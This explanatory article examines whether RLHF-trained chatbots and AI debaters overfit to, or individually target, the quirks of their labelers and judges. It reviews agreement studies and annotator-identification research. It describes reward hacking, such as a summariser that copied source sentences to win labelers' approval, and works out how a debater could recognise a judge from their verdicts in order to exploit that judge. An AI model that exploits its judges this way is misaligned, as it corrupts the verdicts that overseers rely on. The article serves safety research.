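# Can AI Models Overfit to the Individual People Who Judge Them? Evidence from Human-Feedback Training and Its Meaning for AI Debate

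## What does it mean to overfit to the people who give the feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model when nobody can write down a formula for a good output. People compare the model's outputs and say which they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the preferred ones. Developers have used RLHF mainly for chatbots. For mathematics and code, they can often use a program to check answers instead, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that subjective or context-dependent tasks still need human judgment.

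Researchers call the people who supply that judgment labelers or annotators. There may be a few dozen of them or thousands, each with their own tastes and blind spots, and a model that learns from them learns something about them as well as about good answers. In machine learning, overfitting means picking up features of the training data that do not hold elsewhere. In RLHF, the training data includes the labelers' judgments, so a model can overfit to the labelers. This is a concern for chatbots and possibly a larger one for AI debate, a training method in which models argue in front of a judge and earn reward by winning.

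### From comparisons to a trained model

A labeler typically sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Scores out of ten would carry more information, but they are hard to keep consistent. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried them first in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project. Two good labelers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted as the model changed during training. The team switched to asking labelers which of four texts was best.

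Developers then fit a reward model to the choices. This is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The standard way to fit it comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity small:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

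Here x is the prompt, a is the answer the labeler chose, b is the answer the labeler rejected, and r is the reward model's score for an answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, so σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeler picks a over b. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Σ adds up the natural logarithms over all n comparisons in the dataset. A choice that the reward model gave a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one it gave 10% adds 2.3.

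The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so a labeler's harshness cancels out if it applies equally to every answer, but affects the result if it applies to only one kind of answer. The formula also has no variable for the person choosing. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that the reward model averages over everyone who gave feedback, and the result may match no single person's preferences. If seven out of ten labelers prefer a short answer and three prefer a long one, the best-fitting reward is about 0.85 higher for the short answer. The difference would be the same if all ten were wavering and each chose the short answer 70% of the time.

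The last stage trains the policy, the model that developers want to improve. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. A penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from where it started, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything the labelers saw. In the largest summarisation runs of Ziegler and colleagues, 60,000 human labels supported two million scored attempts by the policy, or more than thirty per label. Each additional attempt gives the policy another chance to be rewarded because of an error in the reward model.

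### Debate makes persuasion the task

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for questions that a person could not judge unaided. Two debaters, which can be copies of one model, see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and this verdict is a zero-sum reward for the debaters. In one of their examples, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passport offices before the debate. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, the best way to win is to argue honestly and convincingly.

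The judge pool is the set of judges whose verdicts train the debaters, and it is persistent if the same judges return throughout training. Irving and colleagues expected people to differ in how well they judge, and suggested taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges or giving more weight to the better ones. They also thought that optimal debaters would probably try to influence belief bias, the human tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right. That could help or hurt, depending on whether belief bias is easier to reduce or to amplify.

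Human time is expensive, so the 2018 proposal allowed a model that predicts human verdicts to decide most debates. Later training runs have relied heavily on model judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a version of GPT-4-Turbo tuned on human verdicts from earlier debate studies, and took its confidence in a debater's side as the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed language model, polled it eight times per debate, and rewarded each side with its share of the votes. Neither run trained the debaters directly on human verdicts.

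### Four parts of a judge's score

Write x for an argument (or any other output) and j for one particular judge or labeler. The score that j gives to x can be split like this:

score_j(x) = quality(x) + shared bias(x) + idiosyncrasy_j(x) + noise

In a chatbot's answer about getting red wine out of a carpet, *quality* means that the method works and the reader can follow it. Training improves quality, as intended.

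*Shared bias* is an error that most judges make in the same direction. For example, longer answers look more helpful, a bias that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the common errors in preference data. An answer may therefore win a comparison because it contains extra paragraphs, even irrelevant ones. Training then increases length as fast as it increases quality, and recruiting more labelers does not help because the new ones share the bias.

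*Idiosyncrasy* is a stable way in which one judge differs from the others. For example, one labeler may mark down any answer that recommends calling a professional because of a bad experience with one. When training pools all the judges' verdicts, these quirks partly cancel out. If the quirks are independent, the typical size of what remains in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of judges. With four judges, half of one judge's typical quirk remains, and with a hundred, a tenth.

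*Noise* is the part of a score that would change if the same judge scored the same answer again. Its causes include misclicks and tiredness at the end of a long shift. Noise averages out over enough comparisons, but with too few, a reward model may fit some of it.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labels in nearly the same way, into a true value, a difficulty of the item that affects everyone, stable tendencies of the annotator, and situational noise. In its example of a stable tendency, two annotators each check twice the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. One has the medical knowledge to call it true both times, while the other calls it false both times. The paper adds that on matters such as offensiveness, people can hold different standards and apply them consistently, in which case a departure from the average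 is not a mistake. Idiosyncrasy here covers both gaps in knowledge and differences in standards, since a policy can exploit either.

Peer review shows how large individual differences between judges can get. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed about 240,000 ratings that some 12,600 experts gave to published biomedical papers. In their most detailed model, differences in the experts' overall severity accounted for 11.5% of the variation in ratings, differences in what each expert valued for 49.5%, and the papers together with their journals for only 7%. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for chatbot labeling, because the experts rated only papers they already thought worth recommending, and did so on a three-step scale, which left less room for differences in quality to show. The distinction between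 severity and values still applies, because a judge's severity cancels out when they choose between two answers or two debaters, while what they value still affects the choice.

The split is an idealisation, and scores alone do not fully reveal its parts. Each score combines quality and shared bias, so separating them takes an outside check, such as an answer key. Separating idiosyncrasy from noise takes repeated judgments by the same person. Noise is also harder to distinguish from bias than the formula suggests. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that inconsistent labeling leaned in particular directions. Some of what looks like noise is therefore one of the two biases, and more data will not remove it.

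### Which failure is which

"Overfitting to the labelers" can describe several different things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

In ordinary overfitting, a reward model memorises the comparisons in its training set and does worse on new comparisons by the same people. Reward hacking is different, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy does get better at earning the reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the reward is an imperfect measure of quality, so past some point the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. If the flaw is a bias that new judges share, such as a preference for padded answers, bringing them in will not expose it either.

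In pool-level overfitting, the policy learns what pleases the training judges on average, including quirks that didn't cancel out and that outsiders don't share. Its outputs keep winning on new prompts when the same judges decide, but win less often with held-out judges, whose verdicts played no part in training. This is a practical worry for any chatbot because, as Chaudhari and colleagues note, the people who evaluate a model may not be the ones who trained its reward model.

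Individual targeting means behaving differently towards different judges to exploit the idiosyncrasies of each. Suppose that, in a pool of four judges, Ana, Ben and Chloe are too easily impressed by statistics and Dev by personal stories. A debater that uses statistics in every debate has overfitted to the pool, but it isn't targeting individuals, because it does the same thing whoever is judging. A debater that gives Ana statistics and Dev a personal story is targeting them, and to do this it must be able to tell from something in the exchange which of them is judging.

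Pool-level overfitting doesn't require a model to tell judges apart, as individual targeting does. Individual targeting can also exploit quirks that cancel out across the pool. If Ana rewards statistics exactly as much as Dev punishes them, a debater that treats everyone alike gains nothing from either quirk, but a debater that can tell Ana from Dev gains from both by using statistics only with Ana.

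In two training set-ups, debaters by definition have no reason to tell individual judges apart. The first has only one judge, such as the unchanging model that Kenton and colleagues used. The debaters can still exploit every habit of that judge just by learning what wins. In the second, developers first fit one reward model to the verdicts of a whole pool of judges, so the same argument earns the same reward whoever is nominally judging. Debaters have an incentive to target individual judges when the reward depends on which judge is present, for example when the judges' own verdicts reach the debaters or when developers build a separate reward model for each judge.

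### An early warning

Researchers have worried about fitting models to their own labelers for about as long as they have used RLHF on language models. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, very small by present standards, on choices made by workers for the contractor Scale AI. They warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate such a model with the same people who trained it. A good result shows that the model fits those people's judgments, but not that the judgments capture what anyone cares about. Training also rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labeling process. The paper includes samples of the model's output so that readers can judge for themselves.

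Their own summarisation results showed why. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, which was suspiciously good for GPT-2. When the team examined the summaries, they found that the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. The team had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. They also suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. That would explain why labelers liked the trained model slightly less than a crude baseline that repeated the source's first three sentences.

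If other labelers would have taken the same shortcut, this was reward hacking; if not, it was pool-level overfitting. We can't tell which without outside labelers. It was not individual targeting, because the training records held the text, the four options and the choice but not who made it, and all the feedback went through one reward model. The 2019 warning was about quirks of a labeling process, not about a model learning to tell one labeler from another.

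In debate with a small, persistent pool of human judges, by contrast, the same few people would return hundreds or thousands of times, their verdicts could reach the debaters directly, and the debaters' sole task would be to persuade them. No published study appears to have trained debaters this way and then looked for targeting. If developers withheld every identity signal (a name, an ID number or anything else that states who is judging), could the debaters still learn to tell the judges apart?

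## Are labelers' quirks stable, and can a model recognise them?

A debater can tell judges apart without an identity signal only if the judges differ in lasting ways and those differences leave a detectable trace. Nearly all the evidence on both points comes from datasets that record who labeled what. The people in these datasets compared chatbot answers, rated tweets or wrote quiz questions, but none of them judged a debate, so the findings apply to debate only by analogy.

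### How often labelers agree

Labelers often disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) looked at two datasets in which several people had judged every pair of answers. Their preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

Developers more often report an agreement rate, which is how often two people make the same choice when they see the same outputs. The published rates compare different groups of people. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports how often these training labelers agreed with each other, and how often held-out labelers did. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022)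 compares crowdworkers with Anthropic's own researchers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which describes an earlier OpenAI project, reports agreement among labelers, among researchers, and between the two groups.

Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick one text out of four, so guessing would give 25% agreement, rather than the 50% expected with two texts. The last column of the table corrects for this by setting guessing at 0% and perfect agreement at 100%.

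| Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: training labelers with each other | 2 | 72.6% | 45% |
| InstructGPT: held-out labelers with each other | 2 | 77.3% | 55% |
| Summaries, 2020: labelers with each other | 2 | 72% | 44% |
| Summaries, 2020: researchers with each other | 2 | 73% | 46% |
| Anthropic, 2022: researchers with crowdworkers | 2 | about 63% | 26% |
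| Summaries, 2019: researchers with each other | 4 | about 60% | 47% |
| Summaries, 2019: researchers with labelers | 4 | 46% | 28% |
| Cheerful story endings, 2019: researchers with labelers | 4 | 38% | 17% |

(InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time. The table treats their rates as agreement on pairs, since Ouyang and colleagues compare them with the 2020 figure for pairs.)

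After the correction, people within one group agree about equally well across these projects. The low figures all compare researchers with labelers. In 2019 the researchers agreed with each other much more than with the contractor's workers, so either the workers were less careful or they applied a different standard. That gap is avoidable, since on one subset of the 2020 comparisons labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, at least as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Screening does not explain good agreement, because InstructGPT's held-out labelers agreed well without taking the screening test that the training labelers passed.

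But an agreement rate cannot show whether labelers disagree because of random errors or lasting differences in taste. Suppose all labelers want exactly the same thing, but each errs at random with probability e. Two of them agree when neither errs or both do, so their agreement rate is (1 − e)² + e², which is 72.6% when e is about 16%. The rate would also be 72.6% if nobody erred but any two labelers had lasting differences in taste that put them on opposite sides of 27.4% of comparisons. A model could learn a great deal about individual labelers in the second case, but nothing in the first.

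Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This gain doesn't show whether labelers' quirks are stable, because voting cancels one person's consistent tastes just as well as their random mistakes.

### Asking the same person twice

Asking labelers to judge the same pair twice shows whether their disagreements come from random mistakes or fixed tastes. Labelers who only make random mistakes will match their own earlier choices no more often than they match a colleague's, while labelers with fixed tastes will repeat every choice. Labelers are therefore idiosyncratic if they agree with themselves more often than with others, provided that both rates come from the same people and the same items.

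According to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), this test-retest method takes time and money, and people may become careless or tired when they see old items again. Developers rarely use it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used RLHF datasets, the same person hardly ever rates the same output twice.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in only 51 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called that answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

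If independent slips fully explained the 68% self-agreement rate, each person would have slipped 20% of the time, which is more than enough to produce InstructGPT's disagreements without any difference in taste. But the 68% can't simply be applied to InstructGPT's labelers. It comes from 75 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a failure to repeat. And InstructGPT's labelers had training and written instructions, while these participants were just saying which answer they would rather receive. The test does establish that nobody should read a disagreement between two labelers as a difference in taste without checking how consistently each of them repeats their own choices.

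Some labels reflect no real preference. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They reviewed 44 cases in which a person had given identical content clearly different scores, and judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them. Because they picked the cases for being inconsistent, the count can't be used to estimate how common this is.

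They also point out that repeat tests miss stable differences in how labelers interpret the same word. One labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third may want advice they can act on. A labeler who always reads the word the same way is reliable and will pass every consistency check, but will still disagree with colleagues whenever an informative answer is cold. A policy that could recognise this labeler could dependably exploit that reading.

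### Predicting one person's labels

Researchers can test whether differences between labelers last even if no one labels the same item twice. Noise in a person's label on one item doesn't help predict their label on the next. So if a model predicts a person's new labels better when it is given that person's identity, something about the person has persisted.

Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, argued that much disagreement between labelers is plausible variation, not error, and urged researchers to release each person's labels instead of merging them. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, collected eight datasets that keep each person's labels separate and called the collection TID-8. They trained language models to predict how a particular person would label a particular text, and gave the models information about that person in two forms.

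An annotator embedding is a list of numbers that the model learns for each person, much as it learns one for each word. An annotation embedding is built only from the person's labels on other items:

annotation embedding = (1/(n − 1)) Σ v(label)

Here n is the number of training items the person labeled, v(label) is a list of numbers that the model learns for each possible label, and the sum runs over all the person's items except the current one. The result is an average over labels, so it reflects how often the person uses each label but not which texts they apply it to. If someone calls most tweets offensive, their average ends up close to v(offensive).

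Both forms helped. With BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, accuracy on a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators rose from 47.1% to 64.6% when the model had both. On an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, it rose from 63.0% to 70.0% with annotator embeddings alone. The gains were limited to annotators in the training data. When Deng and colleagues tested on other people, the embeddings gave no benefit, and on the sentiment data they made predictions clearly worse.

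Part of this would be useless to a debater, because a tendency to label everything as negative cancels out when a judge has to choose between two sides. The humour dataset is the closest of the eight to a judge's task, because its 1,059 annotators said which of two texts was funnier or called it a tie. On that dataset, annotator embeddings raised BERT-base's accuracy from 54.3% to 58.2%. So people's comparative choices also have a stable personal part, though a fairly small one in this case.

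*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) tested whether the personal part of labelers' ratings is mostly a matter of age, gender or background. (The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what an individual is like from the average of their group.) It used data from 5,002 people, who had each rated about 22 online comments as toxic or not. The baseline was a shared language model with a separate output layer for each person. A second version added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. A control version had the same extra layers but assigned people to groups at random.

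Real demographic groups did not significantly improve on the baseline or on random groups. For most groups, the randomised version had the highest average score. Once a model has a person's own labels, their demographic group seems to add little.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, seem at first to have found the opposite, using ratings from the same source. Their model predicted how offensive a person would find a comment on a scale from 0 to 4. With the text alone, it was off by 0.88 points on average. Adding either demographic details or answers to a short survey about the person's experiences online reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69.

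The two results are compatible. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* tested what group membership adds to a person's own record. Fleisig and colleagues left that record out of their best model, so the profile was its only information about each person. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of profile answers belonged to more than one person, so a full set usually identified a single person rather than a group.

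Arbitrary ID codes, by contrast, did not help. Putting one in front of the text raised the error from 0.88 to 0.92, and when Deng and colleagues did the same with their sentiment data, BERT-base's accuracy fell from 47.1% to 39.2%. With only 20 to 40 labels per person, a model may have too little data to link a meaningless code to that person's labeling habits. It does better with a description of the person or a representation designed for the purpose.

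### Recognising people by what they write

The models discussed so far were given the labeler's identity, or at least a profile of the person. A debater without that information would have to infer who is judging. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that a language model can do this.

The study used three datasets that test language understanding. For MNLI, 380 workers wrote about 400,000 sentences. For each one, a worker read a premise and wrote a sentence that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and a model has to identify which. OpenBookQA has 5,457 multiple-choice science questions by 84 workers, who also wrote the wrong answers. CommonsenseQA has 11,096 questions by 132 workers. In all three datasets, a small group of workers wrote a large share of the material. The most productive OpenBookQA worker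 wrote about a quarter of that dataset.

A worker's writing habits can reveal the answer. For example, if an MNLI worker tends to use the word "never" when writing a sentence that contradicts the premise, a model that learns this habit can get that worker's items right without understanding them. Geva and colleagues tested for this in several ways, all with BERT-base.

They first added the worker's ID to each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The OpenBookQA and MNLI gains were statistically significant, but the CommonsenseQA gain could be chance (p ≈ 0.12). Information about who wrote an item can therefore improve a model's accuracy.

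Next they removed the IDs and trained the model to identify the writer from the text, choosing between the five most productive workers and "other". They scored it by F1, which combines the share of a worker's items the model finds with how often it is right when it names that worker. A perfect score is 1. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 for the top five CommonsenseQA workers and was 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA worker. On MNLI it stayed below 0.5, so a model may not reliably recognise even people who write thousands of sentences.

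They then tested the model on workers whose items it had never seen in training and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for all five groups of unseen workers. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI, and was the same or higher for the rest. Results for single workers were mixed on all three datasets.

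Accuracy could drop on new workers simply because those workers wrote harder questions. To rule this out, Geva and colleagues held out one productive worker at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that worker's items into the training set, removing as many others to keep its size constant. If the worker's questions were simply hard, training on a few of them should barely help with the rest. On CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy instead rose by 10 to 20 points for every top worker, so the model had lacked familiarity with the writer. On MNLI the change was marginal, and the authors attributed the earlier differences there to difficulty.

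This is good evidence that a model trained on a few people's work learns those people's habits along with the task, and the authors recommend testing on different people from those in the training data. But judging is very different, because these workers wrote the text that the model read. Every example carried its author's vocabulary and habits, and the correct answer depended on what the author had chosen to write. An RLHF labeler picks between two texts that a model wrote, and a debate judge may return only the name of the winner. If so, the transcript given to the debater contains none of the judge's words.

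Geva and colleagues also trained their model specifically to name the writer, using items labelled with who wrote them. A debater would get a reward only for winning, so it would learn to recognise judges only if that helped it win. However, BERT-base is tiny by present standards, and a current model could probably reach much higher F1 scores on the same text.

### From a sentence of explanation to a bare verdict

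Many judges write more than a bare verdict but less than a full question, such as a sentence or two of reasons. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of text in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*. In their main dataset, VariErr, four people read the same pairs of sentences, said whether one followed from the other, and explained why.

The four labelers had visibly different habits. One wrote the longest explanations, and another chose "neutral" most often and used more words such as "might". To check whether the items explained these differences, the researchers shuffled the four names within each item 5,000 times. The real differences were much larger than those that shuffling produced.

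A single explanation is still a weak clue, because it is mostly about the sentences it explains. A classifier that saw an embedding of the whole annotation, with the item included, named the right person 41.9% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. So the researchers subtracted the item. They computed one embedding q for the sentence pair and another, e, for the person's label and explanation, scaled both to length one, and removed from e whatever pointed in the same direction as q:

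residual = e − (e · q) q

With this residual, accuracy on one annotation rose to about 57%. Averaging several annotations by the same person raised it much further, because averaging cancels out the subject matter, which varies from item to item, and preserves the person's habits. With averages of 50 annotations, the classifier was right 96% of the time. In further runs, accuracy was 84% with five annotations and 95% with ten. On a second dataset, in which four other people scored whether two questions meant the same thing, accuracy was 99.8% with five annotations.

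The researchers removed everything in the embeddings that they could predict from surface features such as length, punctuation, hedging and first-person words. The classifier still identified people from VariErr 98% of the time, so it was using more than surface style. What remains may include how each person reasons, for example whether they treat unsupported information as a contradiction or as a gap. Knowing that would help a debater more than knowing who likes long sentences.

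The classifier's task was easy in some respects. It had only four candidates to choose from, had more than 200 named examples from each, and always received annotations already grouped by annotator. Chen and colleagues say they do not assume the result carries over to larger groups.

They also trained small language models to imitate each person. For one of these, Qwen3 with four billion parameters, agreement with the person's actual labels on VariErr rose from 47% with no examples to 64% after training on that person's few hundred annotations. Some of the gain must come from learning the task rather than the person. They needed a separate set of trained weights for each person, because when they trained a single model on everyone's data and told it whom to imitate, its imitations were much harder to tell apart. This matters for debate because a debater that faces a pool of judges is also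 a single model, although it may be far larger than the ones in this experiment.

If a judge writes nothing, an observer can identify them only from their verdicts. No experiment described here measured how many verdicts that would take, but it can be calculated for a simple example. Suppose that when one side of a debate relies on statistics and the other on stories, Ana picks the side with statistics 70% of the time and Dev picks it 30% of the time. An observer who knows these habits sees one or more verdicts from one of them, and guesses Ana if most favoured statistics and Dev otherwise. The guess is right 70% of the time after one verdict, 84% after five and 95% after fifteen. If the habits are weaker, at 60% and 40%, it takes about 65 verdicts to reach 95%.

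Having more candidates, or having to discover the habits instead of knowing them in advance, would raise these numbers, while judges who differ on several things at once would lower them. TID-8's results suggest the scale is realistic, since its sentiment annotators supplied only about 40 labels each. But those models knew which labels came from the same person. An observer who sees many judges' verdicts mixed together would also have to work out which ones came from the same judge, and the verdict on a debate comes too late to help in that debate.

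### When is a quirk an error?

One labeler might always misremember the safe dose of a drug, and another might always prefer a plain tone. These habits are equally predictable and a policy could learn either, but only the misremembered dose is clearly a fault. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a way to sort such cases by what the labelers are there to do.

Labelers may be used to extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Any departure from what the designers would have said is then an error, and the designers can overrule it. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when they chose labelers, they counted it against a candidate if their agreement with the researchers was below 75%.

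Labelers may instead be there to provide evidence. If the question is factual, a dissenter's answer deserves weight when the dissenter knows something the others don't, but not when the dissenter is confused. If the question is what a community finds offensive, dissent is part of the answer, and averaging it away loses information. Coyne reads Bai and colleagues' work as an example of the evidence model, because Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. On this reading, the crowdworkers' 63% agreement with the researchers is not necessarily a defect, though Bai and colleagues called it poor.

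Finally, labelers may have authority, like members of a very small legislature. Their views then count because of whom they represent, even if there is no fact for them to be right about. For Coyne, this requires that the labelers be a random or representative selection of the population and that the designers have agreed to be bound by their views. A lone annotator lacks this authority, as would a pool of four debate judges whom a developer picked for their availability.

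A debate mostly uses its judges' verdicts as evidence of which side is right. If Dev is swayed by personal stories, that is an error even if it is stable, and a debater that wins by telling him one has made his verdict worse. But in the debate Irving and colleagues described about a holiday in Alaska or Bali, only some of the considerations are factual. Whether the passport will arrive in time is a question of fact, while a love of beaches is the traveller's own preference. A debater that recognised a beach lover and talked about the beaches would be giving useful advice. Adapting to a judge is harmful when it exploits a quirk that makes the judge less accurate, and which quirks do that depends on what the judge is being asked to decide.

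Some quirks come from vague instructions. InstructGPT's labelers had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left open whether they should apply the company's standard, the public's or their own. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why agreement rates in RLHF are often low. If so, a developer could remove some stable differences between labelers by saying which standard to use, though this would not change personal preferences such as Dev's liking for stories.

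## Do reward models and chatbots absorb the tastes of particular labelers?

Labelers' quirks are partly stable, and a model given a labeler's identity can predict some of them. In ordinary RLHF, neither the reward model nor the policy gets this information, but the chatbot can still learn one person's tastes if that person did enough of the labeling.

### Who did the labeling

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the company kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with full-time contractors. To save money, it assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each, so other contractors' judgments couldn't offset one person's quirks on those items.

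A single ranking of four to nine answers also counted as 6 to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. Keeping each ranking's pairs together in one training step prevented this. That stops a model from memorising individual rankings, but not from learning a taste that a labeler shows in all of them.

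Even fewer people produced most of Anthropic's early data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data when the team looked for its most prolific workers. If that share held for all 162,000 comparisons, each of them supplied an average of about 6,500. The team assessed these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not on whether their choices agreed with anyone else's, and kept working with the ones it liked.

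For about five weeks, Anthropic also retrained its models roughly once a week on fresh feedback and then had crowdworkers judge the new versions. This resembles a persistent judge pool more than a single batch of labels does, but the feedback still went through a reward model without any record of who gave it.

Some public datasets now spread the labeling across more people. PRISM has 1,500 participants. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) trained a reward model on comparisons from 1,391 of them, who supplied about 19 pairs each. MultiPref has 227 annotators. HelpSteer2 doesn't include annotator IDs, so outsiders can't check how much any one person contributed. Researchers can study these datasets, but can learn little from them about the labelers that AI companies employ for their own products in 2026.

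### InstructGPT's tests on other people

OpenAI mostly evaluated InstructGPT with the same labelers who had helped train it, a practice Ziegler and colleagues had called perilous. But it also ran two checks on whether the results held for other people.

Held-out labelers from the same vendors as the training labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the training labelers did. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that their models "aren't simply overfitting to the preferences of our training labelers", though they called the experiment preliminary.

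This rules out severe overfitting, but GPT-3 was easy to beat. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Most people would notice an improvement that large, whatever their tastes, so a few points of advantage that existed only with the training labelers could easily go unnoticed. A more sensitive test would take two equally capable models trained on feedback from different groups of people and have both groups judge both models.

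For the other check, the researchers cross-validated the reward model. They split their labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth. They left out each group in turn and repeated the training with three random seeds. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and those of labelers in the left-out group with 69.6 ± 0.9%.

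The 2.8-point gap is larger than the error margins, so the reward models had probably learned something specific to their own labelers. Since guessing would give 50%, they lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing when the labelers changed. This is direct evidence of mild overfitting to the pool of labelers, and also evidence that most of what the models learned carried over to other labelers.

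But the labelers left out were fairly similar to those included. All of them came through the same vendors and selection process, had the same written instructions and could ask the same researchers questions. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The 3-point gap between such similar groups doesn't show how large the gap would be for users elsewhere. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained strong models on preference labels from weaker ones and found that good results on new data from the same source could hide a failure to transfer to other preference datasets. Those datasets differ in more than their labelers, so the result is only a general reason to be cautious about tests on similar data.

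Each of InstructGPT's cross-validated reward models also learned from about 32 people. If the labelers contributed equally and their quirks were independent, averaging 32 people would shrink the typical quirk to about 18% of one person's, while averaging four would shrink it to only 50%. The gap could therefore be much larger for a reward model trained on four debate judges.

An average over people can also hide a bad result for one of them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, trained one reward model on the pooled choices of eight simulated users. The model predicted their choices with an average accuracy of about 72%. Its accuracy was between 58% and 86% for seven of the users, but only 35% for the eighth, whose tastes often conflicted with the others'.

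For the same reason, neither of OpenAI's checks could detect individual targeting. The reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is reading it, so it had no individual targeting for the cross-validation to detect. If a policy did adapt to each of its training judges, its win rate would probably fall with held-out judges, but that fall would look the same as one caused by learning only the pool's average taste.

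### One reward for people who disagree

A pooled reward model averages over its labelers, as Chaudhari and colleagues pointed out. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which each of n labelers has a weight of 1/n. In practice, each labeler's weight is their share of the comparisons, so those who label more count more.

Suppose that Eva supplies 40% of the comparisons and six colleagues supply 10% each. The answers differ only in format. Eva picks an answer in bullet points over one in paragraphs 90% of the time, while each of her colleagues does so 40% of the time. If every person counted equally, bullet points would win 47% of comparisons and paragraphs would get a slightly higher reward. Weighted by the number of comparisons, bullet points win 60%:

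0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%

The best-fitting reward is then about 0.4 higher for bullet points, although six of the seven labelers prefer paragraphs. More data in the same proportions wouldn't change this, because the reward model is fitting its data correctly.

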